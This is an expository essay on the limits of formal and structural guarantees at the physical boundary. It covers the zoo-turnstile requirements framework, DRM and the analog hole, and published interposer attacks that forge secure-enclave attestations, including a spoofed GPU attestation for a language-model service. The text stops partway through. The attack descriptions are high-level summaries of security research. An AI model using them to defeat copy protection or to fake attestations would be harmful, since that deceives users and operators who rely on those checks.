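# Where structural safety guarantees fail at the boundary with the physical world

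## What does a structural guarantee promise, and where does it stop?

A structural guarantee is an assurance about a system that rests on a proof, a cryptographic protocol or a hardware design rather than on the operator's good conduct. For example, when a bank card signs a payment with a secret key inside its chip, the shopper relies on mathematics and the chip, rather than on the clerk's honesty as with cash. Engineers have built structural guarantees into film discs, processors, cameras and vehicle controllers, and several research groups want to build them into AI chips and AI systems.

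Each of these guarantees holds inside a formal system, which is a set of precisely defined symbols and rules. Anything people use also has sensors, users and a physical machine, and the boundary is where the formal description meets them. The best-known gap at a boundary is the analog hole in copy protection. A studio can encrypt a film all the way to the screen, but the film must become light and sound before anyone can enjoy it, and a camera can record it at that point. The term can also describe any similar gap, where something has to leave the formal system to be useful.

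### What a proof, a signature and a threat model cover

A proof is a chain of reasoning that leads from stated assumptions to a conclusion by fixed rules. A proof about software might show that a program never crashes on any input. Testing cannot show this, because testers try only some of the inputs. Researchers commonly use a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks every step, so that readers do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

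Such proofs used to take a great deal of labour. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the verified operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and around 165,000 lines of proof, and *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the work of verifying it at roughly twenty person-years. Language models have reduced that labour, and Donaldson saw the step change in the models of late 2025. *Pre-QED* examines one result, Anthropic and Theorem's OSS-Verify project, in which an AI agent writes machine-checked proofs that the existing test programs of open-source libraries never crash. The project took on 239 such programs across 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, which hardly anybody needs to read.

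What somebody does need to read is the statement at the top. It has the form

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⊢ P

where the symbol ⊢ means that the property P follows from the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. The assumptions have to be compatible with one another, because from a contradiction any conclusion follows and the proof is then valid and worthless. They also have to be true of the system that somebody has actually switched on. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) keeps these two conditions apart: logic can show that the assumptions can hold together, but not that they do hold in the deployed system. A statement about the world that a guarantee needs and does not itself prove is a premise.

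A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the number against the message, and the check fails if a single character has changed. A successful check establishes that a person or device with access to the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true. For example, a thermometer with a signing chip, left beside a radiator, will produce validly signed but wrong readings of the room temperature. The check also identifies the signer only if nobody has copied the key and nobody can compute a valid signature without it. The second condition is a conjecture about how hard certain mathematical problems are.

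A threat model is the list of adversaries and actions that designers intend a guarantee to withstand. A lock maker might list picks and drills but leave out the thief who takes the key from a coat pocket. Such omissions are reasonable, because nobody can design against everything, and a promise of security has no exact meaning without such a list. But the guarantee implies nothing about actions that are off the list, so the threat model is in effect another premise, that nobody will do anything else.

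### The zoo turnstile

In the 1990s Michael Jackson, a software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out a way to write down where a guarantee stops. They developed it in several papers, including Jackson's "The World and the Machine" and their joint "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave sums up the joint paper by saying that requirements concern only the environment.

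The machine, in their terms, is the computer and program that somebody is going to build. The world, or environment, is the part of reality that the machine will interact with and in which the customer will judge the results. A requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. A specification S describes what the machine must do at its interface with the world, in terms the machine can observe and control. W stands for the premises, the things that are true of the world whatever the machine does. They fit together like this:

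W, S ⊢ R

If the premises hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirement follows. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, stresses that it must follow with no further knowledge of the world, so anything the argument needs has to be in W. (The letter varies. Jackson wrote E, for environment, and Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, who apply the scheme to machine learning, write D, for domain.)

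Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked the scheme through on a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A stripped-down version goes as follows:

- R: nobody enters without paying.
- S: the barrier unlocks only after a coin.
- W: nobody can climb over the barrier, and the coin detector responds only to coins.

R follows from W and S because people can enter only through the barrier, the barrier opens only when the machine unlocks it, the machine unlocks it only when the detector sends a signal, and the detector sends a signal only when someone inserts a coin. One proof can cover this reasoning, and another can show that the program conforms to S. Neither proves W, though researchers dispute how much of the physical world a formal description can capture. If a teenager jumps over the barrier, R is false even though the program has done exactly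 what S demands and both proofs are still valid. The same happens if a metal washer sets off the detector.

Jackson and Zave's own version is more careful, and the care brings out how many premises a small device needs. They start from five kinds of event. A visitor pushes the barrier to a halfway position; a visitor pushes it fully home and so gets in; a valid coin goes into the slot; the turnstile receives a locking signal, or an unlocking one. The machine takes part in all of these except the entry, which it has no way of detecting, and it controls only the two signals. The requirement is that entries never outnumber coins. (Strict alternation of coins and entries would annoy teachers who pay for a whole class.)

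No programmer can implement this requirement as it stands, because the machine cannot detect entries. Jackson and Zave therefore look for a fact about the world that ties entries to something the machine can detect. The mechanism makes pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes. The machine then only has to stop pushes from outnumbering coins.

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

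The left-hand inequality comes from W, and the machine has to secure the right-hand one. It can do so because of a further premise that nobody can push a locked barrier as long as the locking and unlocking signals alternate. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. The machine therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier after a push that uses up the last coin in credit. Waiting within that limit is desirable, since another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

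Suppose the damper wears out and a second visitor can push after 500 milliseconds. A controller that locks after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but a visitor occasionally gets in without paying, even though nobody has attacked the system.

Jackson and Zave also want visitors who have paid to be able to enter. They point out that no machine could literally ensure this, because a queue or a police cordon might be in the way. So before any proof begins, they weaken the customer's requirement and ask only that the machine itself not prevent entry.

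Climbing and false coins do not appear in their list of premises. The assumptions about both are in the definitions. "Enter" means pushing the barrier all the way, so a person who climbs over has not formally entered. "Coin" means a valid coin, and treating it as an event the machine takes part in presupposes that the slot never signals for anything else. Premises are easy to miss when they are contained in definitions, because a proof checker takes definitions as given.

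### Sensors, people and hardware

The boundary runs through three places, and the premises at each are of a different character.

A machine gets information about the world only through the signals from its sensors. Jackson's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to which a misleading control panel contributed. An indicator showed a valve as shut when it was open, because the indicator's circuit tracked the current in the magnet that worked the valve rather than the valve's position. Some requirements cannot be met by any machine for lack of a suitable sensor. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can meet this requirement, whether or not it has been proved correct.

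Engineers do not usually state their assumptions about sensors. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines such as cars and drones). They gave each assumption one or more subject labels. Of these labels, 53.8 per cent were for the mathematical model and 8.5 per cent were for sensing and perception together. Perception had a smaller share among the assumptions behind safety guarantees than among those behind performance guarantees. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. This seems right, although some papers may include the sensor in the model.

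People are at the boundary wherever a system acts through someone who reads a display or approves a step. A proof can establish that a payment program releases money only after a supervisor presses a button, but the assumptions that the supervisor read the request and was not deceived about it belong to W. These assumptions are hard to check and can change over time. Jackson remarks that a new system can change its own surroundings, and that human habits are notoriously hard to predict. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* similarly distinguishes assumptions about sensor error or response time, which an operator may be able to monitor, from assumptions about human motives, which may be hard to verify directly. Human behaviour was also one of the less common subjects in Li and colleagues' collection, partly because they excluded research on human interaction from the survey.

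A formal guarantee also depends on the hardware that the formal system runs on. A proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical model of the processor that executes it. Lim and colleagues explain that OSS-Verify's model covers a processor design called RISC-V and simple Linux processes, so the guarantee holds only if real chips and real Linux behave as the model does. The proof checker is also a program, and it depends on a compiler, an operating system and a physical computer. Jackson considers it reasonable for practical purposes to trust these components, because manufacturers have engineered computers to behave as their manuals describe. That is fair for a zoo, but it is a much stronger assumption when the adversary has the machine on their desk.

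### A bug, a wrong specification or a false premise

When R fails in spite of a guarantee, it matters where the fault lies, because the repairs have little in common.

The machine may not satisfy S, or the reasoning from W and S to R may contain a mistake. Either is a bug inside the proved part. Jackson's example of a plain programming error is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. As an example of faulty reasoning, *ProofStudio* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts after a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. Mechanical proof checking is good at excluding faults of this kind, but Jackson argues in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that most software failures have other causes.

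One such root is a wrong specification. The machine conforms and the premises are true, but the property that was specified and proved is not the one people wanted. Lim and colleagues built a small example around a library that lets a program open a stream of data, read from it in chunks and close it. The test program that serves as the specification opens the stream, reads once and closes it. OSS-Verify's method correctly proves that this test program never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. But the library has a bug that can make it run past the end of the data on the second read, and programs normally use the library to read in chunks. The proof covers only a single read, though someone who sees the library labeled "verified" may assume it covers every pattern of use.

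Specifications are often wrong even when experts have reviewed them. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can write code together with a proof of its correctness. They judged the reference specification arguably erroneous in 80 of 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's developers had accepted. Some of these disputes are between two defensible readings of an English sentence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an unambiguous error in a formal statement from kinetic theory, the mathematics of gases, that Lean had accepted. A human reviewer noticed that one class of objects in the statement contained only the zero function, which made the statement true but empty.

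The remaining cause is a false premise. S is what everybody wanted and the machine conforms to it, but W is untrue. The vaulted barrier and the worn damper are examples. No checker will find such a fault, and testing will find it only if the test reaches the real world. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) reports an exhaustive check of a program against a model of its surroundings. One defect escaped because the model, the code and the emulator used for testing matched one another but didn't match reality. The researchers found it only when they tested against the production sandbox, the test version of the live service.

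Some failures are hard to classify. If the designers at Three Mile Island had written down "the valve is shut whenever the current is off", that premise would have been false. If they only specified a light that showed whether the current was on, when the operators needed one that showed whether the valve was open, the specification was wrong. Jackson leans towards the second reading and attributes the mistake to the lack of an explicit account of what "shut" meant. The climber at the zoo can also be classified in two ways. If "enter" has its everyday sense, a premise is false, but under Jackson and Zave's definition the formal requirement still holds and fails to capture what the zoo wanted. The classification depends on the text the designers committed to, which is a good reason to write W out in full.

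A programmer can fix a bug and run the checker again. A wrong specification has to be rewritten and a new proof produced. More proving can't fix a false premise, so the options are to change the world (for example, by building a higher barrier), redesign the machine so that it no longer needs the premise, or promise less. Bennaceur and colleagues faced this choice in simulated tests of an automatic braking system. The car sometimes failed to brake for children. Any acceptable system has to do that, so they needed a better system. The car also failed in extreme fog, and they concluded that nobody had properly stated the conditions under which it was supposed to work. Excluding fog from those conditions makes the guarantee true again, but it doesn't make the car any safer in fog.

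## Why could copy protection not close the analog hole?

Digital rights management (DRM) lets a customer play a film or song but restricts what else they can do with it. A licence might allow playback on three machines, or only once. In the notation used for the zoo turnstile, R is that nobody obtains a usable copy without permission, and S is that the player decrypts the work only as the licence allows. R follows only if W also includes the premise that nobody records the player's output. This premise was false from the start, because households owned tape recorders long before they owned DVD players. Studios, engineers and legislators have spent decades trying to make it true.

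### From the disc to the screen

A studio has to protect a film at every stage between the disc and the viewer. *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good* (Seltzer, 2010) goes through these stages in order, starting with encryption. Without the key, the data on the disc looks like a random string of ones and zeros, so copying it is pointless. But the buyer can't watch the film without the key either.

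The buyer needs the key to watch the film, but could also use it to make copies. So the studio gives the key to a player instead, a program or device whose manufacturer has agreed by contract that it will play the film and not copy it. In Seltzer's words, the studio has "shifted the locus of trust, not removed it", because it now depends on manufacturers to build players that their customers cannot modify. It also has two secrets to guard, the film and the key.

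The player decrypts the film and sends it to a screen, and somebody could tap the cable between them. To protect the signal there, HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) encrypts it, and the player checks that the receiving device is approved. The analog hole is at the screen and the loudspeakers, where the encryption ends. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes DRM, points out that anything analog can be converted back into digital form and copied.

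### The customer as adversary

In the usual account of encryption, Alice sends Bob a message that Carol wants to read. Carol may intercept the message and know exactly how the cipher works, but she learns nothing without the key. Cory Doctorow explained in *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (2004) why this does not carry over to copy-protected films: "In DRM, the attacker is also the recipient." Alice sells Bob a disc and a player that together contain the encrypted film, the cipher and the key.

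Engineers can hide the key well, for example in a secure enclave, but the owner has the device at home and unlimited time to attack it. This worried the industry's technical working group in 2005, when a security specialist showed its members how people extract keys from chips. Crockford wrote in *CPTWG 88*, an account of the meeting, that all the methods worked because the attacker had the device. The specialist said his firm could raise the odds of a successful secure device to about 80 per cent, but Crockford doubted even that figure.

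Even a perfectly hidden key would not prevent copying, because cryptography can control who can read a message but not what they do with it afterwards. A general who receives a secret order normally wants it to stay secret, so the sender needs protection only from outsiders. A film's viewer has no such interest in keeping the film to himself.

### Leaked keys and flawed players

The best-known defeats of copy protection did not involve the analog hole. DVDs were encrypted with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which was first broken in 1999, after outsiders took apart a software player from the company Xing to see how it decrypted discs. DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, then spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts.

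In 2010 the HDCP master key, which is used to generate the keys in individual devices, became public. *Steal This Movie* (Wang, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2013) says that this made the scheme useless, and that protection built into hardware is brittle because it is hard to replace after a leak. But HDCP survived in later versions, and Microsoft's developer guide *Hardware DRM* recommends version 2.2 for high-definition films. Software schemes have leaked too. heise online's *Researcher extracts DRM key from Microsoft and downloads Netflix movies* reports that a researcher found weaknesses in the software version of Microsoft's DRM and obtained the keys to films.

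These are failures inside the scheme. A player that leaks its key does not meet S, and the manufacturer can at least try to build a better one or withdraw the old key. Crockford feared that attackers would publish keys faster than the studios could revoke them, but the defenders might keep up. The analog hole remains even when every key is secret and every player works as it should, because a customer can point a camera at the screen without breaking any part of the scheme.

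### One copy for everyone

A copy made with a camera is often poor, and most people would not go to the trouble of making one. Whether that matters depends on how many people need to. Biddle, England and colleagues, four engineers at Microsoft, argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002) that very few do. They started from three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed work in a form that permits copying.
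2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

Under the first two assumptions, an unprotected copy enters circulation, and under the third, it reaches everyone who wants it. The darknet of the title is all the ways people pass on such copies, from discs lent between friends to file-sharing networks. Doctorow used this argument against the common defence that DRM is only a speed bump for average users. Average users do not have to defeat the protection themselves, because they can find a copy from somebody who has with just a search engine.

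A little arithmetic shows why better protection helps less than one might expect. Suppose that each of n buyers independently has a probability p of making a good copy and sharing it. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each buyer has a one in 100,000 chance of beating the protection and there are a million buyers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.995 per cent. Making the protection ten times harder to beat lowers that chance only to 63 per cent, and with ten million buyers it returns to 99.995 per cent. Real buyers are not independent, since one person's method often works for everybody else. Biddle and colleagues call a scheme with this weakness "break once, break everywhere", and give the DVD system as the prime example.

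Copies also leak before films reach buyers. Seltzer cites a 2003 analysis that attributed more than three-quarters of film leaks to insiders. She also recalls that the organization that runs the Academy Awards sent its voters 6,000 special-purpose DVD players to protect advance copies. The voters found the players annoying, and copies leaked anyway.

A leaked copy undermines copy protection only if people can find it and get it while they still want it. Biddle and colleagues write that if copies could reach everyone instantly, even sophisticated DRM would be inherently ineffective, but if people shared only within small isolated groups, even a weak scheme would work very well. Actual file sharing falls between these extremes, and legal action can restrict it. After courts ordered the file-sharing service Napster to block copyrighted songs, its library shrank and its users left. Measurements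 of Gnutella, a successor without a central index, showed that a tiny fraction of participants supplied most of the files, which gave lawyers a manageable number of targets.

In 2002, file size was also an obstacle, because a film took so long to download that most people preferred to rent one for a few dollars. That obstacle has gone now that streaming services send whole films over home connections. Others remain, since a copy of a football match is worth little the next morning, and a document with twenty authorised readers has far fewer people who could copy it. Biddle and colleagues restrict their claim to mass-market works and exclude military, industrial and personal secrets. Their argument still looks sound for mass-market works, at least those that people only watch, read or listen to.

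### Signals, laws and watermarks

One way to stop customers from recording the output is to make recorders that block copying. Macrovision, an early version of this, altered the analog signal from a DVD player in a way that viewers did not notice but that spoiled a videotape recording. Doctorow tells of a friend who wanted to copy *Toy Story* to tape because her children smeared jam on discs. She connected the cables correctly but got an unwatchable tape. A gadget for about $10 would have solved her problem, but she did not know it existed.

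Macrovision covered only standard-definition pictures. Stereophile's *Closing the Analog Hole* described high-definition analog signals as "in the clear". Another system, CGMS-A (Copy Generation Management System for analog video), attached a label to the signal stating whether copying was allowed. The label had no effect unless the recorder read and followed it, and many recorders did not. Next TV's *Fire In the 'Analog Hole'* reported that the television company HBO complained about this uneven compliance and wanted a law.

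The US Congress had considered a broader law in 2002. Senator Fritz Hollings's bill would have required anti-copying technology in every "digital media device". Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, listed products it would have covered, including baby monitors and a talking toy fish.

The *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005* was narrower. Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced it that December. It would have banned the sale of devices that convert analog video to digital form unless they obeyed both CGMS-A and a second mark called VEIL. VEIL's developer had first used it to let televisions send signals to toys. Damages would have ranged from $200 to $2,500 per device, and a deliberate commercial violation could have led to five years in prison. The bill exempted professional equipment, devices already sold, and screens that could not record.

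The film industry's trade association demonstrated analog copying to support the bill (UPI, 2006). Felten asked the company that sold VEIL for the specification, because the bill would have made it part of the law. The company required $10,000 and a promise not to discuss the specification with anyone, he wrote in *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law* (2006). The official record on GovInfo lists no action on the bill after it was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. EFF, which campaigned against such proposals, says that none became law.

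The bill would probably have left the hole open even if it had passed. It applied to devices that receive an analog video signal in certain formats through a cable, so it would not have covered a camera recording the light from a screen. The law would also have applied only in the United States, and by the reasoning of Biddle and colleagues, one copy from abroad would have been enough to defeat the protection.

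Watermarks looked more promising because they are part of the picture or sound itself. A watermark is a faint pattern that people do not notice but a detector can find, and a good one might survive being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. A player that finds the mark in a copy can refuse to play it. This addresses the one-copy argument without having to prevent the leak, since a leaked copy is useless if no player accepts it.

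The recording industry tried watermarking with the Secure Digital Music Initiative. When Felten submitted a conference paper on the weaknesses of the initiative's watermarks, the industry's trade association threatened to sue him but backed down after EFF took up his defence. At the time of the 2005 bill, Sound & Vision's *Behind the VEIL* described the initiative as "long-dead" and its watermarks as easily removable.

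Biddle and colleagues had predicted this, for several reasons. They knew of no watermark that withstood simple changes to the file. Most schemes put the same secret key in every detector, so a single leaked key would defeat them all. The owner of a personal computer can replace a software detector. A hardware detector is hard to update, and they expected it to become ineffective within days. The 2005 bill allowed for repairs to VEIL detectors, but the timetable had to account for an 18-month manufacturing cycle. Biddle and colleagues' argument is weaker for a sealed disc player, which is harder for its owner to tamper with, but people can play their copies on other devices.

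Another kind of mark is the fingerprint, which differs for each buyer. It does not stop anyone from copying, but if a copy turns up on the internet, the seller can look up who bought it. Biddle and colleagues thought fingerprints were technically sounder because the seller keeps the only key, although buyers who pool several copies can damage the marks. Fingerprints offer a weaker guarantee than the original requirement that no copy should get out, since they only put whoever leaks a copy at risk of being identified.

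### Sound on its way to the loudspeaker

Two results from 2026 undermine the older advice to studios that recapture at least reduces quality. Both concern the point at which a decrypted work leaves the protected part of a computer but is still digital, so the term "analog hole" applies only in its wider sense.

The first case concerns Widevine, Google's DRM system, in the software-only form common on desktop computers. In *Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard*, Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in Widevine's protocol that could allow unlimited viewing. They designed a corrected version and proved it secure with Tamarin, a tool for checking cryptographic protocols. Two members of that team, Roudot and Sabt (2026), later reported in *Defective by Design* that Widevine's decrypted output has no protection. They recovered both sound and picture,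 at worst with a negligible loss of quality. This does not invalidate the proof, which covers only the protocol and not what leaves the player.

Hardware-backed DRM was meant to be stronger because it keeps the keys and the decryption inside a secure enclave, but decrypted sound still has to cross from the protected part of the computer to the audio hardware. Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues (2026) used this design weakness to extract lossless audio at the top levels of both Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady. They did so without special equipment, an implementation flaw or a compromised licence server. They say in *Now Playing in Plaintext* that the industry had believed these levels to be unbreakable and had assumed that intercepting the output took special equipment and added noise.

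The list of affected services includes Netflix, Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Prime Video and HBO Max, but only the two Netflix entries involve hardware-backed protection. Spotify's standard service, Amazon and HBO Max were using Widevine's software-only level, and Apple's scheme is unidentified. The finding is also limited to sound, because video can travel to the screen over a link that HDCP encrypts.

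Microsoft had promised less than "unbreakable" protection. Its developer guide says that the hardware protects keys and decrypted video. For audio, the guide calls only for a lower security level and allows services to leave the sound unencrypted. On that reading, the hardware met its specification, and anyone who assumed it protected the soundtrack was assuming more than Microsoft had promised.

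Ruytenberg and colleagues reported the problem in September 2025 and still listed the vendors' response as pending in June 2026. The remedies they discuss are all unattractive. Sending sound only over HDCP-protected connections would exclude most loudspeakers and headphones. Building protection into the audio hardware would make all such hardware now on the market obsolete, and a microphone could still record the sound from the loudspeaker.

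### What is a delay worth?

Copy protection can still be useful, because a studio may want only a head start. Seltzer describes how cinemas guard a new film in the hope that enough people will pay to see it while the only copies are grainy. Large-format and 3D screenings make those copies an even poorer substitute, since a camera does not capture what makes the screenings attractive. Estimates of how long DRM lasts vary widely. Doctorow said that people break it in minutes or days, and rarely months. Biddle and colleagues wrote that DRM systems typically last months to years, but noted that few people had wanted what those systems protected.

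The best evidence on whether delaying a crack protects revenue comes from computer games. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games released on the Steam store between 2014 and 2022 with a protection system called Denuvo. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a game lost about 20 per cent of its revenue if somebody cracked the protection in the first week, but only 5 per cent if the crack came after six weeks. heise online's *Games* reports that after twelve weeks sales were so low that a crack made practically no difference. The percentages are rough because Volckmann had no sales figures and estimated them from user reviews and player counts. But more expensive or more popular games were not cracked sooner, which makes it less likely that the losses came from differences between the games rather than from the cracks.

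These results do not apply directly to films. Games lack the usual analog hole because a recording of the screen only shows one person's session and can't be played as a game. To copy a game, someone has to defeat its protection, and if part of the game runs on the publisher's server, the customer never receives that part. Biddle and colleagues also thought programs were easier to protect than films or music, although they noted that people had broken every software protection scheme then in use. For a film, protection can delay a clean copy but not a camera recording.

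Biddle and colleagues point out that stronger DRM can also drive away paying customers, because a song with restrictions is less useful than the same song from the darknet. They expected a vendor to earn more from unprotected files. For games, Volckmann's results suggest keeping the protection for the first twelve weeks and then removing it.

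## What does a secure enclave prove when someone else holds the machine?

A film studio worries about customers who have the player at home. In cloud computing, the customer has the secret and someone else has the machine. If a hospital rents a server to analyse patient records, the company that runs the server can normally read everything in its memory. Cloud companies vet their staff and log what they do, but the hospital still depends on their good conduct.

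Secure enclaves are meant to replace that dependence with a structural guarantee. An enclave is a region of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's operator. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what software it has loaded. Of the three dominant server products, Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that runs these virtual machines, ordinarily has full access to them, but Intel and AMD designed their enclaves on the assumption that it is hostile.

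### Encryption, measurement and signatures

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works. When a customer starts a protected virtual machine, a small separate processor on the CPU chip generates a random key for it. An encryption engine on the same chip uses this key to scramble data on its way out to the memory modules and unscramble it on the way back. The hypervisor never has the key, so it can see only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data.

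Encrypting a virtual machine's memory is not enough, because the hypervisor decides which piece of physical memory the machine gets. It could supply the wrong piece, or an old copy of the right one, without decrypting anything. AMD's chips keep a table that records the owner of each page, and the processor checks it before allowing access.

The customer also wants to know that the server is running the customer's own software. Before the virtual machine starts, the separate processor computes a measurement, a short number that would differ if anyone had changed a single byte of the starting software. It signs a report containing this number with a key derived from fuses set at the factory. The customer checks the signature and AMD's certificate for the key, and compares the measurement with the expected one.

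*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra link in Intel's chain of signatures. One Intel enclave creates the key that signs reports. Another enclave certifies that key, using a key that belongs to the individual processor, and Intel issues a certificate for the processor's key. Anyone who steals the processor's key can therefore certify signing keys of their own.

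A valid report establishes that a genuine chip, with a known version of its firmware, started from exactly this software. Several things that a customer might want to know do not follow from it:

- **Whether the software is any good.** Asad and colleagues write that a measurement is "identity, not behavior". If the software has a backdoor, the chip will correctly measure and sign it.
- **Whether the service will keep running.** The operator can switch the machine off at any time.
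- **What has happened since the start.** AMD's measurement covers only the launch. Intel's TDX also has registers that can record software loaded later.
- **Where the machine is.** A server in a guarded data centre and one in a garage produce the same kind of report.

For an enclave, R is that nobody except the customer can read or alter the computation, and S describes what the chip does. W contains many assumptions. According to Asad and colleagues, these include that AMD manufactures the chips honestly and keeps its master keys safe, that the separate processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws, that the cryptography is strong, and that whoever houses the running machine will not physically tamper with it. In most clouds the same company houses the machine and runs the hypervisor, so a customer who uses an enclave to avoid trusting the company's hypervisor must still trust the company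 not to tamper with the hardware.

### Two thousand times the memory

SGX began on personal computers, where it could protect up to 512 MB of memory. A virtual machine with a large database or an AI model needs far more, so the server designs raised the limit to about 1 TB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes what the designers gave up to raise it.

The older design changed the encryption with every write. If k is the key, a the address in memory, d the data and v a version that changes each time, the ciphertext was in effect

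C = E(k, a, v, d)

The server designs leave out the version:

C = E(k, a, d)

This kind of encryption is called deterministic, because the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory can't read the data but can see when a value recurs. If a location only ever holds "yes" or "no", an observer who learns the answer once can tell which it holds from then on.

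Intel's server memory encryption also lost integrity and replay protection against people with physical access. Integrity protection assures that nobody has altered the data in memory, while replay protection stops someone from putting back an old ciphertext that was valid when the processor wrote it. Without a version to check, the processor will decrypt the old value and continue running.

Checking versions takes time and space, and the overhead grows with the amount of memory. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, writes that Intel discontinued the older design partly for performance reasons. Intel (2025) cites its 2021 publication, which put physical attacks of this kind outside what the new encryption protects against. Trading this protection for performance was sensible for a server in a locked building, as long as nobody later used the same server somewhere without physical security.

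### What the interposer studies found missing

An interposer is a small circuit that sits between a processor and its memory and can observe or alter the traffic between them. Four studies in 2025 and 2026 used interposers to attack server enclaves. The researchers also assumed that the attacker controls the server's ordinary software, as a hostile operator would.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploited the recurring ciphertexts on Intel servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the team obtained a signing key with less than $1,000 of hardware and forged SGX reports that passed Intel's standard verification. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. On the test network of Secret Network,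 one of the four, a forged report was enough to obtain a secret seed meant only for trusted machines.

A month later Chuang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, extended the result to DDR5, the memory in current servers, with an attack called TEE.fail. They again spent less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment; earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines rated "UpToDate", the highest status in Intel's verification, so a customer who insisted on fully patched servers would have had no warning. With a stolen key they could sign a report about any software, including software running outside an enclave.

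AMD had recently added a feature that stops the hypervisor from seeing even the ciphertext of a protected virtual machine. The feature does not stop someone who observes the memory modules directly, and Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a program inside such a virtual machine. Intel told them that no update could change the encryption engine in existing processors.

TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. These GPUs also produce attestations, and a service that promises private AI may give its users one report for the processor and one for the GPU. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, they could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, without any enclave protection and still passed Nvidia's check. The attestation came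 from a real GPU, so they did not need to break Nvidia's signature. A user of such a service could have received a valid attestation for a GPU that never handled the conversation.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exposed a different gap. The processor could not tell whether the memory was returning the contents of the address it had asked for. The attack used a device that cost less than 50 euros and worked on DDR4. Intel reports that the attack let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that on AMD's system it let them put backdoors into a virtual machine without raising suspicion. Intel and AMD had already issued fixes for BadRAM, an attack that the same team published in 2024, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

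The fourth study, from September 2026, concerned freshness, the assurance that memory holds the latest value. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone blocks a new line, the old one remains and still makes sense. Their device, built from $159 of parts, dropped selected writes, and the processor kept using the old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active attack of this kind on DDR5, since TEE.fail only observed memory traffic.

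On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original state. They also replaced the measurement of their own virtual machine, so that it could run a backdoor and still get a valid report describing trusted software. Intel's optional stronger mode, which adds a cryptographic integrity check, blocks the attack on the victim's virtual machine but not the false measurement.

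The two DDR5 studies produce false reports in different ways. In TEE.fail, an attacker signs the report with a stolen key, which Intel could in principle revoke. In DDRop, the genuine chip signs a wrong number with its own key, much as a working thermometer beside a radiator gives the wrong temperature for the room.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel said it would not assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, because it had not promised protection against such attacks. Its later statement, *TEE.fail* (2025), did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Asad and colleagues go further and argue that the results "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. If tampering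 with the memory connection breaks the guarantee, the designers were right to state that the guarantee assumes no such tampering.

The logic is sound, because the four studies show only what happens when one part of W is false.

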